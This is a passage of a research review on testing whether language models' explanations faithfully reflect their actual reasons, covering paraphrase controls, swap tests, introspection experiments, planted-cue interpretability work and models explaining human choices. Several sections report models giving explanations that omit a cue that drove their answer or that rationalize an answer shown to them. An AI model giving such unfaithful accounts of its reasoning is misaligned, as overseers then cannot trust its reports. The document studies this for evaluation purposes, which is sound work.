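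This creates a problem for tests of explanations. About 137 answers changed along with the patient's gender, but if a paraphrase would have had the same effect on an answer, its explanation was correct to omit gender. An experimenter could easily mistake that omission for a hidden bias. The explanation's actual fault would be omitting that the answer depended on the wording.

The word-insertion test has the same weakness. If any odd adjective in front of "horses" would have changed the answer, "joyous" wasn't the reason, and an explanation that omits it shouldn't lose marks. Inserting several other adjectives in the same place would help show whether the change depends on "joyous" or would happen with any odd adjective.

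Yang and colleagues propose comparing each edit with a harmless paraphrase that changes about the same share of the text. For each question i, they calculate:

Δᵢ = change in the answer probabilities after the edit − change after the paraphrase

If the average is clearly above zero, the edit had more effect than rewording alone. Comparing probabilities is more sensitive than counting changed answers, because it detects changes that leave the answer the same, such as a fall from 95% to 85%.

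With this correction, many apparent effects disappeared. An earlier study had concluded that models making treatment decisions were sensitive to patients' gender and to the style of the text. When Yang and colleagues reanalysed its data, only five of 120 tests were significant. The method still detected a clear effect of gender on a task where models inferred people's occupations from their biographies.

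Random sensitivity to wording should push answers in both directions, while a bias towards women should push them mostly in one. Yang and colleagues therefore also use a regression that estimates the average shift in a given direction. In the nurse example, swapping the genders moved the choice by 44 percentage points in the direction expected from bias. Rewording alone seems unlikely to have caused this shift, but Matton and colleagues report no paraphrase of that question for comparison.

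A paraphrase is an imperfect control. Even if it changes as many words as the edit does, it changes different ones, and rewording a symptom may affect a diagnosis more than replacing a pronoun does. The test could then miss a real effect of gender because it is no larger than the effect of paraphrasing.

Image edits have similar problems. *Counterfactual Tests for Measuring Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness in Visual Language Models* (2026) removes an object from a picture and checks whether the model's explanation reflects the change. Because editing may leave other traces, the researchers also had the software reconstruct pictures without removing anything. In a manual check of 141 examples, 87.9% of the edits and their descriptions were correct, so roughly one in eight apparent failures could have come from a faulty edit.

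Experimenters can also make the same change in several ways, as CHIVE did with the names in the code. In a hiring experiment, they could indicate gender with a pronoun, a title or a first name. If all three have the same effect, the particular wording probably isn't responsible. First names may also suggest age or social class, so a result that holds for both names and pronouns would be more convincing than one from names alone.

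Paraphrase comparisons give averages, so they can't show whether gender changed one particular answer. To test that, the experimenter would have to write several paraphrases of both the original case and the edited one, and run each many times. If the first candidate wins under every wording as a woman and loses under every wording as a man, an explanation that cites only experience has left out gender, which decided the outcome.

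## Controls, scoring and agents whose reasons are known

Editing a case can change a choice merely because the wording is different, and every swap test has a similar weakness. If observers predict a hiring model's choices better from its own explanation than from a substitute, the explanation may track the model's reasons, or the substitute may have been vaguer, longer or about a different job. The experimenter needs a control for each of these differences, and also needs to know that a true explanation would pass the test.

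| What can mislead | Example | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Wording and length | The substitute is longer or sounds more confident | Rewrite both explanations in one style and length, and test a paraphrase of the original |
| An implausible pairing | Praise for paediatric experience ends up beside an accountant's CV | Take the substitute from an explainer that gave the same answer in the same case |
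| Random variation | The model would have changed its answer anyway | Run the unaltered condition again |
| Judges who can see the condition | A rater expects swapped explanations to fit badly and marks them down | Hide the condition from the rater |
| Two variables that change together | The substitute has a different reason and a different author | Vary the reason and the author separately |

The controls need checking too. Zhang and Wu, who gave altered rationales to a checker model, had people review samples of the alterations. Only 36 of 50 paraphrases meant to preserve the original meaning did so by a strict standard, or 43 by a more lenient one, and 42 of 48 corrupted rationales were valid corruptions. Bad paraphrases make the control more disruptive, and bad corruptions make the real manipulation weaker. Both errors shrink the difference between the two, so they can't explain Zhang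 and Wu's large effects, but they might explain why another study found no difference.

They also reran the unaltered condition on all 400 questions, because they couldn't fix the random seed of the commercial models. One repeat shows how often answers change spontaneously on average, but not which individual answers are unstable.

One of their annotators did not see the model's verdict or know why an item was in the sample. This is good practice, but the annotator still read the rationale, and a corrupted rationale is often easy to recognize. Blinding works better in a same-answer swap, where both explanations fit the choice.

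A *crossed design* separates the effects of two variables by testing every combination of them. To separate a model's reasons from its style, an experimenter could have two models each write up both models' reasons, which gives four texts. If observers predict a model best from its own reasons, regardless of which model wrote them up, then style doesn't explain the result.

*Can LLMs Introspect?* (Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel, 2026) found two such variables in tests like Lindsey's, where a model reports whether a researcher has added a concept to its internal activity. On those trials the activity was both altered and unusual, and a model might be detecting only that it was unusual. Singh and colleagues added trials in which the prompt told the model to be obsessed with a concept and nobody altered its activity. Llama-3.1-70B and Qwen-3-32B often reported an internal intervention on these trials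 too. Even when they could answer "prompt manipulation" instead, they couldn't reliably distinguish it from an internal intervention. Singh and colleagues could run the experiment only on open models, so the Claude models that Lindsey tested might do better.

### Looking inside for a planted cause

Eftekharizadeh made the most thorough attempt to find out whether an explanation draws on the cause of an answer, by planting a false expert opinion in multiple-choice questions. Without the expert's sentence, the models chose the wrong option the expert endorsed about 22% of the time across 2,116 questions. Adding the sentence raised this by 68.3 percentage points in Qwen3-1.7B, 63.8 in Llama-3.2-3B and 65.0 in Qwen3-8B, but only about 30 in Llama-3.2-1B, which was added to the study later.

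The explanations credited the expert in at most 1.8% of items for every model except Qwen3-8B (6.4%). Eftekharizadeh read every apparent mention found by a word search, then looked for mentions the search had missed and found only eight across 8,464 explanations. Seven of the eight broke off just before naming the expert because they reached the 48-token limit, so longer explanations might have credited the expert somewhat more often.

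Eftekharizadeh tested whether the explanations used the cue without naming it by looking for three kinds of internal evidence, each with its own control.

*Attribution* means disabling or replacing parts of the model one at a time to see whether a few of them account for most of the cue's effect. Some parts matter for producing any fluent text, so the control is a random set of parts of the same kind from the same layers. In earlier work on answers, with a different cue, 24 of 476 parts had recovered 91% of the effect, 2.85 times as much as the random set. For explanations the ratio was 1.85, below the 2.0 that Eftekharizadeh had required, and the effect was also too small relative to its variability.

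*Transport* means copying the model's internal activity from when it answers into the model as it explains. This shifted the explanation by 0.194 on Eftekharizadeh's measure. Copying activity from a run in which the expert had named a different option shifted it by 0.189, so nearly all of the effect came from inserting any activity from elsewhere.

*Recoverability* means finding a pattern in the model's activity that reveals which option the expert named. Such patterns were easy to find, and on unseen questions they accounted for 94% to 97% of the variation between versions of a question with different cues. Eftekharizadeh then erased the pattern or replaced it with the pattern for another option. The effect was measured by how far the probabilities for the explanation's first word moved, relative to how far they moved when the expert's sentence itself was changed.

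Erasing the pattern in Llama-3.2-3B had the strongest effect, at 0.28% of the effect of changing the sentence (95% confidence interval 0.22% to 0.35%). Erasing a random pattern with similar geometry had a reliably smaller effect. Eftekharizadeh also scrambled the labels that recorded which option the expert had named, then fitted a new pattern in the same way. Erasing this meaningless pattern reproduced 61% to 76% of the effect, with edits of similar size.

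The rule, set in advance, used the share of the effect that the control reproduces:

nuisance share = |effect of the control pattern| ÷ |effect of the cue pattern|

The upper end of its confidence interval had to be below 50%. That threshold is a judgement call, and the other 24% to 39% of the effect may have depended on which option the expert named. Another requirement, which every model passed, was too lenient to matter because it allowed the control's effect to be as large as 10% of the effect of changing the sentence, about 36 times the largest cue effect in the study.

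In the two Qwen models, the cue pattern had either no detectable effect or one of about 0.01%. Only Llama-3.2-1B met the full criterion, and only when Eftekharizadeh replaced the pattern instead of erasing it. This effect was about 0.05% and exceeded both controls in all three repetitions. However, the edits to the cue pattern were about three times as large as those in the scrambled control and twelve times as large as those in the random control, and a larger edit could easily have a larger effect, whatever it represents. When Eftekharizadeh erased the pattern, the edits were all of similar size and there was no clear effect.

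### The expert who disagrees

The study also changed two things at once. When the model has to explain answer A and the experimenter changes the expert's opinion from A to B, the expert both names a different option and disagrees with the answer being explained. The explanation may change only because of the disagreement. Eftekharizadeh acknowledges that the design can't separate the two effects.

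A crossed design could separate the effect of the expert agreeing with the answer from the effect of which option the expert names. The experimenter would pair each of answers A and B with an expert who names A and an expert who names B. Each option would then be the expert's choice once among the agreeing pairs and once among the disagreeing pairs. A simpler version would keep answer A and compare experts who name B and C, since both disagree with it.

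The model also had to explain the expert's option even when it would not have followed the expert, so some of its explanations justify a planted answer.

### Why a failure means "not established"

When a control reproduces an effect, the effect is no longer evidence that the explanation used the cue, but it isn't evidence that the explanation ignored the cue either. Eftekharizadeh edited one position in one layer, chosen because the cue was easiest to read there. That tends to be an early layer, close to the raw words, and the explanation may depend on a later one. The model may also have encoded the cue in a form that these edits couldn't reach. The expert's sentence was still in the prompt, so the model could have read it again while explaining.

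Eftekharizadeh therefore concludes only "not established" from a failed control, and only for the route it tested. The same caution applies when a same-answer swap makes no difference, since too few cases could also produce this result. To conclude more, an experimenter has to show that the test would have detected tracking if there had been any.

### Training a model to have known reasons

Experimenters can show this by running the test on an agent whose reasons they have chosen. Plunkett, Reddy and colleagues (2025), in *Self-Interpretability*, created 100 such agents by giving fictional characters random preferences. Macbeth, for example, chose between condos that differed in five attributes, such as ceiling height, each with a random weight from −100 to 100. The researchers trained GPT-4o and GPT-4o-mini, both now old, on 50 choices by each character, without stating the weights in the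 training examples.

The models then made 50 new choices per character, and the researchers used a regression to estimate the weights behind them. These *learned weights* correlated .84 and .87 with the intended ones. In separate conversations, the models considered more choices and reported only how heavily they were weighing each attribute. The reports correlated .54 with the learned weights for GPT-4o and .50 for GPT-4o-mini. Estimation error in either set of weights would lower these correlations, so the reports may have been somewhat more accurate than they look.

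Plunkett and colleagues were right to score the reports against the learned weights instead of the intended ones. If a model never learned Macbeth's dislike of high ceilings, a report that mentions it would be false.

They also asked the original models, without the training, to report weights for the same choices. These reports correlated only .10 and −.01 with the learned weights. Because the weights were random, the original models could not work them out by guessing what a typical buyer wants, as a rationalizer would. This avoids the problem in Nisbett and Bellows's experiment, where observers could guess the correct reasons.

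Further training on correct reports for half the characters raised the correlations to .74 and .75 for the other half. The correlations also rose for new characters, whose tastes the researchers had not set, from .46 to .71 and from .40 to .70. This second result is harder to interpret because common sense could have guided both the choices and the reports.

Plunkett and colleagues don't claim that the models introspected. Training on the choices may have separately taught the models to describe the matching weights. The outside observer used for comparison also had little information. Someone who saw Macbeth's 50 choices could estimate his weights with a regression, as the researchers did, and might well be more accurate than the model's report. The experiment therefore shows that the reports track the weights, but not that the model has more information about its weights than an observer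 could work out.

### An agent that should fail

Calibration also requires an agent whose choices have known causes but whose reports of those causes are wrong. In *Identifying Introspection From the Inside*, Atkinson, Plunkett and Bau (2026) trained Qwen3-32B on characters' choices and saved it at two points in training, which gave them one agent with accurate reports and one with inaccurate reports.

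| Version of the model | Correlation of its choices with the intended weights | Correlation of its reports with the weights behind its choices |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier | .82 | .25 |
| Later | .92 | .83 |

A good test should pass the later version and fail the earlier one. The comparison is imperfect because the later version's choices also match its weights more consistently. Atkinson and colleagues therefore made 32 more closely matched pairs by training both versions on the same new character. They kept only pairs in which both models scored at least .9 on choices, but one scored above .9 on reports and the other below .3.

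They used these pairs to try out a test that ignores the content of the reports and measures whether the same parts of the added training matter for choosing and for reporting. The average similarity was .34 in the accurate reporters and .08 in the inaccurate ones, a difference of .26 (95% interval .16 to .36). The two groups overlap, so a low score is weak evidence that a particular model reports inaccurately. Atkinson and colleagues suggest that some accurate reporters with low scores may be "correct confabulators", whose true reports come from an unrelated mechanism.

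Smaller models in the same family learned to choose well but never learned to report their weights accurately, and two reported weights that correlated negatively with their real ones. So a model's skill at a task does not show whether its explanations are true. These agents are also much simpler than a recruiter or an ordinary hiring model, so a test that works on five fixed weights could still miss reasons that take the form of a rule, an exception or a vague impression.

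### Predicting oneself and predicting another model

In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) used a second model as a better-informed outsider. They trained the first model to predict properties of its own responses, such as whether its next number would be even or whether it would pick the more wealth-seeking option. They then trained the second model on the same number of facts about the first, and tested both on new kinds of prompts.

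Llama 3.1 70B predicted its own behavior correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o predicted Llama's behavior correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o predicted its own behavior correctly 49.4% of the time, while Llama predicted GPT-4o's correctly 36.6% of the time. Each model predicted its own behavior better than the other model did, so greater general ability can't explain the advantage. More training examples didn't close the gap.

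Binder and colleagues also changed GPT-4o's behaviour by training it on 1,000 responses from a Claude model, without giving it any information about the change. On prompts where GPT-4o's behaviour had changed, its predictions matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time.

These are predictions of a model's answers, not its reasons. Binder and colleagues suggest that a model could work out its answer internally and then report whether it is even. This would give it an advantage over any outsider, even if it didn't know why it gives that answer. In the experiment most relevant to explanations, Llama and GPT-4o predicted whether hints or follow-up questions would sway Llama's answers. Llama showed no such advantage, with 74.5% of its predictions correct compared with 76.5% of GPT-4o's.

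Later studies disagree about how much models know about themselves. *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language* (2025) tested 21 open models on topics that included grammar. According to Atkinson and colleagues, similarity between models largely explained the apparent advantage of self-reports in those tests. *Strangers to Themselves* (2026) had models predict how often they would show various behaviours. When the models were given a record of their own past behaviour, their predictions correlated .19 with the actual frequencies. Claude Sonnet 4's predictions from the same records correlated .28. The models predicted their own behaviour no better from their own record than from another model's.

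By contrast, *Me, Myself, and π* (2026) reports that frontier models do have privileged access to their own tendencies, though the ability doesn't transfer simply between tasks or models. The small advantage that Mayne and colleagues found for models' own explanations also suggests such access.

Singh and colleagues accept that Binder's models had information an outsider lacked, and that Plunkett's controls against guessing were strong. They object that simulating an answer or reciting stored self-knowledge isn't the same as monitoring one's own states. They also show that a test can easily reward guessing. In one earlier study, a model learned to predict labels that researchers had derived from its internal activity. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers that saw only the input text, and these did as well or better. In a swap test, a similar program could serve as a rationalizer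 to compare with the explainer.

### Paired cases and clustered people

Most swap tests judge the same case under two conditions, and the analysis should use that pairing. Suppose raters judge whether 100 explanations identify the attribute that drove the choice, before and after a swap:

| | Match after the swap | No match after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Match before the swap | 68 | 17 |
| No match before the swap | 2 | 13 |

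The match rate falls from 85% to 70%. *McNemar's test*, which Zhang and Wu also used, uses only the 19 cases that changed, of which 17 stopped matching and 2 started matching. If the swap made no difference, the changes should split about evenly between the two directions, and a split at least as uneven as 17 to 2 would have a probability of about 0.0007. An analysis that treated the two sets of 100 as unrelated would give about 0.01, because it would ignore that most cases had the same result both times.

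The test assumes that the pairs are independent. They aren't if two explainers exchange reasons, because each reason then appears in two results. The experimenter can handle this by treating each exchange as one unit.

Repeated answers from one person cause a similar problem. Wu's 200 swaps, of which 91% went undetected, came from 50 people with four swaps each. Because someone who catches one swap is more likely to catch another, a standard correction reduces the sample size:

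effective sample = number of results ÷ [1 + (results per person − 1) × within-person correlation]

With an assumed correlation of 0.3, the 200 results are equivalent to about 105 independent ones (200 ÷ 1.9), and the approximate 95% margin of error grows from 4.0 to 5.5 percentage points. Wu's published interval, 86.2% to 94.2%, matches the calculation for 200 independent results.

The assumed value is reasonable. Thirty-nine people detected nothing, so the other 11 made all 18 detections. Depending on how the detections were spread among those 11, the correlation was roughly between 0.19 and 0.43, which gives a margin of 5 to 6 points. The main finding easily holds with that margin, but a comparison between two groups of 25 people might not hold.

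Language models produce clustered data too. A hundred runs on one pair of CVs give a precise estimate for that pair and almost no information about other pairs. The analysis should resample whole people, or whole cases with all their runs and paraphrases.

### A protocol that combines both swaps

The following design tests a hiring model's explanations of its own choices.

1. Write down the target, the scoring rules and the thresholds before collecting the main data, and develop the materials on separate cases. In Eftekharizadeh's study, erasing the cue pattern in Llama-3.2-1B had a clear effect on the questions used to settle the design, but not in the final test.

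2. Build the calibration agents. Train copies of a model to weigh attributes differently, as Plunkett and colleagues did, and estimate their learned weights from new choices. For a tracker, have a program state the attribute that contributed most to each choice. For a rationalizer, give a separate model only the case and the answer.

3. Show every pair of CVs in both orders and run each version about 20 times. Keep the versions with a stable choice, including plenty in which two agents choose the same candidate for different reasons.

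4. Run the outcome swap. In separate conversations, ask for the reasons with the real answer in the transcript, with the other answer edited in, and with the answer hidden. Balance the cases so that each candidate is the original choice and the shown choice equally often.

5. Have raters who don't know the condition record whether each reason fits the original choice, the shown choice or both. Mix in explanations of unswapped answers. Count objections separately.

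6. Run the rationale swap on explanations of real answers. Remove any statement of the answer and rewrite all the explanations in one style and length. Observers then predict the model's choices in altered cases, using no explanation, the model's own, a second paraphrase of its own, one from an agent that gave the same answer, or the rationalizer's.

7. Have people check a sample of the paraphrases, and repeat the unaltered conditions to measure random variation.

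8. Compare conditions within each case and resample whole cases. The main result is the loss in accuracy when observers get the same-answer substitute instead of the model's own explanation. Put this loss on the scale that the calibration agents provide:

calibrated score = (model's loss − rationalizer's loss) ÷ (tracker's loss − rationalizer's loss)

If observers lose 20 points with the tracker, 2 with the rationalizer and 8 with the hiring model, the hiring model's score is (8 − 2) ÷ (20 − 2), or one third. If observers lose about as much with the rationalizer as with the tracker, the test can't separate the two, and the experimenter should change the cases before testing anything else.

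9. Read the two results together:

| Reasons after the outcome swap | Same-answer substitute | Interpretation |
|---|---|---|
| Stay with the original choice | Makes predictions worse | Evidence that the reasons track both the choice and something about the process |
| Stay with the original choice | Makes no difference | The model can recover its choice, but tracking of the process is not established |
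| Follow the shown choice | Makes predictions worse | The model can rationalize, but its ordinary reasons still carry information about how it chooses |
| Follow the shown choice | Makes no difference | The model behaves like a rationalizer here, and tracking is not established |

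## Testing models that explain human decisions

A model that explains a person's choice has only the evidence in its prompt, such as the options, the choice and perhaps some of her other choices. As with the recruiter and the two CVs, the model could describe its own reasoning faithfully and still be wrong about her. The experimenter therefore needs independent evidence of how she decided.

### Reasoning rewarded for good forecasts

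Zhu, Xie and colleagues (2025), in *Using Reinforcement Learning to Train Large Language Models to Explain Human Decisions*, tried to get one model to both predict and explain people's choices. They used choices13k, a dataset of choices between gambles, with 13,102 problems for training and 1,462 for testing. In one problem, people could take $27 for certain or a gamble with a 90% chance of $25 and a 10% chance of $92. About 71% took the gamble.

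Qwen-2.5-7B, a small and now old model, had to reason step by step and then forecast the share of people who would choose each option. The researchers trained it with this reward:

reward = 1 − |forecast share choosing B − actual share choosing B|

The model could receive up to 0.5 more reward for putting its forecast in the right format after the reasoning. The reward did not depend on whether the reasoning was true.

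Training reduced the model's root mean squared error on new problems from about 26 percentage points to 12. Two other versions, which the researchers trained to forecast without reasoning, did equally well, so writing out reasons didn't make the forecasts more accurate. It did produce text that a psychologist could read.

Zhu and colleagues asked twenty volunteers, most of them researchers or graduate students, to compare the trained model's reasoning with the original model's. The volunteers found the trained model's reasoning more reasonable in 61.5% of comparisons, which is evidence that it is plausible. GPT-4.1 also rated the reasoning, and its ratings rose slightly at first, then levelled off and fell a little towards the end of training.

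The researchers also swapped reasoning between the original and the trained model. They removed each model's forecast, gave the remaining text to the other model and asked it to finish with a forecast. The original model's typical error fell from 26 points to 15 when it used the trained model's reasoning, while the trained model's error rose from 12 points to 26 when it used the original model's.

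This suggests that the forecasts depended on the text, but label leakage could explain much of that dependence. The researchers removed only the formatted forecast at the end, and they classified "producing a final prediction" as one of the five common kinds of step in the reasoning. The other model could have copied a figure from that step. The trained model's mean squared error with borrowed reasoning was .0695, almost identical to the original model's .0694. Either copying or closely following the borrowed argument would produce this result. Removing every stated figure would help distinguish the two.

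The reasoning written by the two versions that had learned to forecast without it did not help the original model, whose error stayed at 27 to 28 points. So a model can forecast people's choices well and still write reasons that don't help another model forecast them.

### Invented people with known motives

The most informative checks used artificial choices, because Zhu and colleagues knew what had produced them. In one set, the simulated people always chose the option with the higher expected value (the average payoff), and the model's reasoning came to focus on expected value. In another, only simplicity mattered to them, so when one option had a single possible outcome and the other had two, two-thirds of them chose the simpler one, whatever the amounts.

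The model learned to forecast the second set to within about 3 percentage points on average. Its reasoning mentioned complexity more as training went on, but complexity aversion rose only from about 16th to about 6th among the psychological mechanisms it cited. About five motives that these people didn't have still appeared in its reasoning more often than complexity aversion, the one they did have.

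Zhu and colleagues think this is probably because the prompt still asked about human choices, and they take the rise as evidence that the reasoning adapts to the data. Both points seem right. But the same prompt was used when the model explained real people's choices. Those explanations cited expected value and risk aversion most, and the researchers suggest that theorists should pay more attention to rational accounts of choice. Some of those citations may reflect writing about gambling experiments in the model's training data rather than what drove the choices.

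The data record the share of people who chose each option, so the model learned to explain the choices of a group. Its explanation for a choice also need not be true of everyone who made it. Of the 71% who took the gamble, for example, some may have compared average payoffs and others may have wanted the $92.

### What the explanation is about

Wang uses this kind of study as a worked example. The model earns credit for prediction and rationale generation, and perhaps for suggesting hypotheses if its reasons name mechanisms worth testing. To claim more, the researchers would have to say what the explanation is about. Wang lists six kinds of target, which for a refused bet could be:

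- a preference, such as how heavily she weighs losses
- a rule, such as "take the higher average"
- the information she used, such as the worst outcome
- the process, such as how long she deliberated or what she looked at first
- the context, such as whether the offer used the word "lose"
- the mix of different types of people in a population

Each target needs different evidence. Eye movements could support a claim about which amounts she looked at, but they are weak evidence of how much a loss would hurt her. For a claim about loss sensitivity, Wang recommends changing the reference point (the amount from which she counts gains and losses), rewording gains as losses, and using gambles that separate loss sensitivity from general risk aversion. An explanation that passes these tests is supported only for that kind of choice in that setting.

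Naming the target first also keeps researchers from listing loss aversion, attention and social norms in an explanation and then claiming success whichever one the data support. But Wang deliberately sets no numerical threshold, so two researchers could accept this standard and still disagree about whether a study had met it.

### One gamble described in two ways

A constructed example shows what it takes to test the explanation "she refused because of loss aversion". An experimenter gives someone 100 and offers her an even chance to gain 110 or lose 100. Later, without giving her anything first, the experimenter offers her a choice between 100 for certain and an even chance of 210 or 0. In both cases, she ends up with 100 if she refuses the gamble and either 210 or nothing if she takes it.

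Suppose a person follows one of three rules. An expected-value chooser picks the option with the higher average payoff. A chooser with square-root utility values a final amount at its square root, so each extra unit of money matters less than the one before. A loss-averse chooser counts gains at face value and losses double.

| Chooser | Gain 110 or lose 100, against keeping 100 | 210 or 0, against 100 for certain |
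|---|---|---|
| Expected value | 105 against 100: gambles | 105 against 100: gambles |
| Square-root utility | 7.2 against 10: refuses | 7.2 against 10: refuses |
| Loss-averse | −45 against 0: refuses | 105 against 100: gambles |

The last two choosers would respond to the first offer in the same way, and "she didn't want to risk losing what she had" would sound right for both. They would respond differently to the second offer only if the loss-averse chooser measures gains and losses from zero. If she already thinks of the certain 100 as hers, ending up with 0 still feels like a loss, and she will refuse again.

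The experimenter can guard against this by also raising the gain in the first offer from 110 to 210. The loss-averse chooser now accepts, because half of 210 minus half of 200 is 5. The square-root chooser still refuses, because half the square root of 310 is about 8.8, which is less than 10. The loss-aversion explanation, with losses counting double, therefore makes two predictions that the rival explanation contradicts. Real people are inconsistent, so the experimenter would need many such gambles with different amounts.

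### Swaps with a recorded human choice

A model that is given only the first offer and the refusal cannot distinguish a loss-averse person from a square-root chooser, because its input is the same for both. The experimenter has to supply some evidence about each person, such as her choices in twenty other gambles, and hold back her answers to the reworded offer and the larger gain. For comparison, a rationalizer gets only the offer and the refusal.

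The experimenter withholds the recorded choice, gives the model a person's history and the first offer, and asks what the person will do and why. If the model cites loss aversion mainly for people who later accept the reworded offer, the explanation came from their histories. If it cites loss aversion only after learning that someone refused, the explanation probably came from the refusal.

Swapping the recorded choice means telling the model that a person accepted a bet she actually refused. A model explaining its own choice might have grounds to reject a false record, but a model explaining someone else's has no reason to distrust the experimenter, so changing its explanation is not a mistake in itself. The test is whether the new explanation takes her earlier choices into account. Suppose she turned down every earlier bet that could lose money. A model that uses this evidence should treat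 the acceptance as out of character. If it says she is comfortable with risk and doesn't mention the conflict, it is fitting a reason to the record it was shown. If it cites loss aversion for both the refusal and the acceptance, with no further detail, loss aversion explains neither choice.

The experimenter can then exchange explanations among people who actually refused the first offer. Suppose 50 of them are loss-averse and 50 have square-root utility, and the model cites loss aversion for 40 of the first group and 10 of the second. An observer predicts that everyone with a loss-aversion explanation will accept the reworded offer and everyone else will refuse it. These predictions will be right 80% of the time with the original explanations and 20% of the time after the two groups' explanations are exchanged. If a rationalizer had cited loss aversion for everyone, the observer would be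 right half the time both before and after the exchange.

Passing this test would be good evidence that the explanations distinguish between people, but a model that predicts choices and adds explanations afterward could also pass. It might notice that someone gambles whenever an offer doesn't mention losing, and label the pattern with the closest textbook term. The offer with the larger gain is a useful further check, because someone who simply avoids the word "lose" would refuse it, while a loss-averse person would accept it. Before testing people, the experimenter should run the tests on simulated choosers that follow the three rules.

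None of the studies in this section reports a full test of this kind. Zhu and colleagues swapped reasoning between two models, not between people who had made the same choice.

### The dispute over Centaur

In 2025, psychologists argued about how much a very accurate predictive model explains. *A foundation model to predict and capture human cognition* (Binz, Akata and colleagues, 2025) introduced Centaur, a version of Llama 3.1 70B trained on a dataset called Psych-101. The dataset contains more than 10 million choices by about 60,000 people in 160 experiments. The training text included the instructions, what each person saw and what they chose, but Centaur learned to predict only the choices.

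For people whose data was not used in its training, Centaur gave the actual choice a probability of about 64% on average, compared with 57% for existing psychological models (geometric averages, calculated from the reported scores). It beat those models in all but one of the experiments where the researchers compared them. It also did well when they changed an experiment's cover story from spaceships to magic carpets, and when they used three options in a task that had only two options, or more than three, in its training data.

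One criticism of Centaur is that it may predict choices without using the task. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) found that it could outperform the psychological models even with no task in the prompt. On other tasks, it did worse than those models when it was not given the person's earlier choices. Xie and Zhu argue that much of Centaur's advantage comes from patterns in the sequence of choices.

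Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, ran a similar test on the four tasks that Centaur predicted best. They removed the instructions, removed everything except the choices, or replaced the instructions with a command to always output the letter J. Centaur still beat the psychological models on all four tasks with the instructions removed or replaced, and on two tasks with only the choices left. It always did best with the original text, so it was using some of what they had removed.

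Liu and Ding conclude that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, but the false-instruction test is weak evidence for this. Centaur is meant to predict what a person did, and the rest of the transcript showed that person pressing other keys. A good predictor should ignore an instruction that the person evidently wasn't following. Removing the instructions also left a full description of each round, including the options and the points, so a reader could often work out the task.

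In *Small Foundation Models of Human Cognition and Behaviour*, Oh and Gobet (2026) trained fourteen smaller models on the same data and used them to separate these sources of information more carefully. In one condition, they kept the layout and the earlier choices but replaced the details of what people saw and the feedback they received with generic placeholders. This removed 75.7% of what the models had learned and made their predictions worse than chance, so these models, at least, did not rely on past choices alone. The experiment didn't include the original Centaur, but a larger model with the same training would probably behave similarly.

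The other criticism would apply even if Centaur used every detail of the task. In *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) object to inferring a human-like mechanism from human-like answers. For a standard reward-learning experiment, they gave other language models a description of how the task worked, without training them on people's choices. Some of these models fitted people's behaviour about as well as Centaur did. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) calls Centaur a step towards a model of behaviour "*sans* cognition", because it offers no mechanism for how people think.

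Centaur also does worse when it has to act without a person's earlier choices to guide it. *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind* (2025) tested it on a card-sorting task that was outside its training data and in which the correct rule changes without warning. Centaur made far more errors than people and often kept using a rule that had stopped working. Binz and colleagues had reported that on another task Centaur, playing by itself, scored about as well as people.

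Binz and colleagues do not appear to have published a direct reply. Some of the criticism seems aimed at a stronger claim than theirs, since they describe prediction as a first step towards a theory of the mind. Centaur outputs choices, not reasons, so there is no rationale to swap. The tests that remove or replace parts of its prompt show only what its predictions depend on, not why people chose as they did.

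### When less than an explanation is enough

Wang considers several reasons for thinking that this standard is too demanding, including that prediction is enough. For some purposes it plainly is, and a good predictor can also help theorists see how much they have left to explain. Oh and Gobet recommend their models for this, while saying that they "explain nothing about how a choice is generated". But prediction is less dependable when the situation changes. Oh and Gobet's models were almost equally accurate on new people in familiar experiments but differed widely in accuracy on new experiments. A model trained only on responses to the first gamble might predict every refusal but have no basis for predicting how people would respond to a reworded offer.

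Another view is that explaining is a form of communication, so an explanation succeeds if it helps the listener. *Calibrating LLM Explanations to Human Decisions with Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies this view. The study collected about 21,000 human decisions, trained a simulator to predict how people decide after reading a text and an explanation, and rewarded a language model for explanations that should lead to good decisions. Helping the listener is a sensible goal for a decision aid, and it doesn't conflict with Wang's standard, since usefulness and faithfulness are separate.

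Defenders of models also point out that people's reports of their own reasons are flawed, and the choice-blindness experiments support them. It would be unfair to dismiss a model's explanations for a fault that human explanations share. Wang replies that psychologists don't take people's reports at face value either, and check them against other evidence. Because these reports are flawed, a person's own account can't settle whether a model has explained her decision correctly. Both she and the model may be giving the most obvious reason for refusing a bet.

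The most persuasive view is that models can already help explain decisions in limited settings. Binz and colleagues describe a study in which people chose between two products, each rated by four experts of differing reliability. The language model DeepSeek-R1 generated a possible explanation, that people picked the product with more positive ratings and used the most reliable expert to break ties. The researchers turned this into a formal rule, which fitted the choices better than the three strategies in the original study but much worse than Centaur.

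The researchers then looked at choices that Centaur predicted and the rule did not, where people had picked the product with fewer positive ratings because a more reliable expert liked it. A revised rule that weighed the number of positive ratings together with the experts' reliability fitted about as well as Centaur. The strategy the model suggested was specific enough for individual choices to contradict it, and some did. But the researchers revised the rule after seeing which choices it had missed, so the revised rule still needs testing on new products where rival strategies would lead to different choices.
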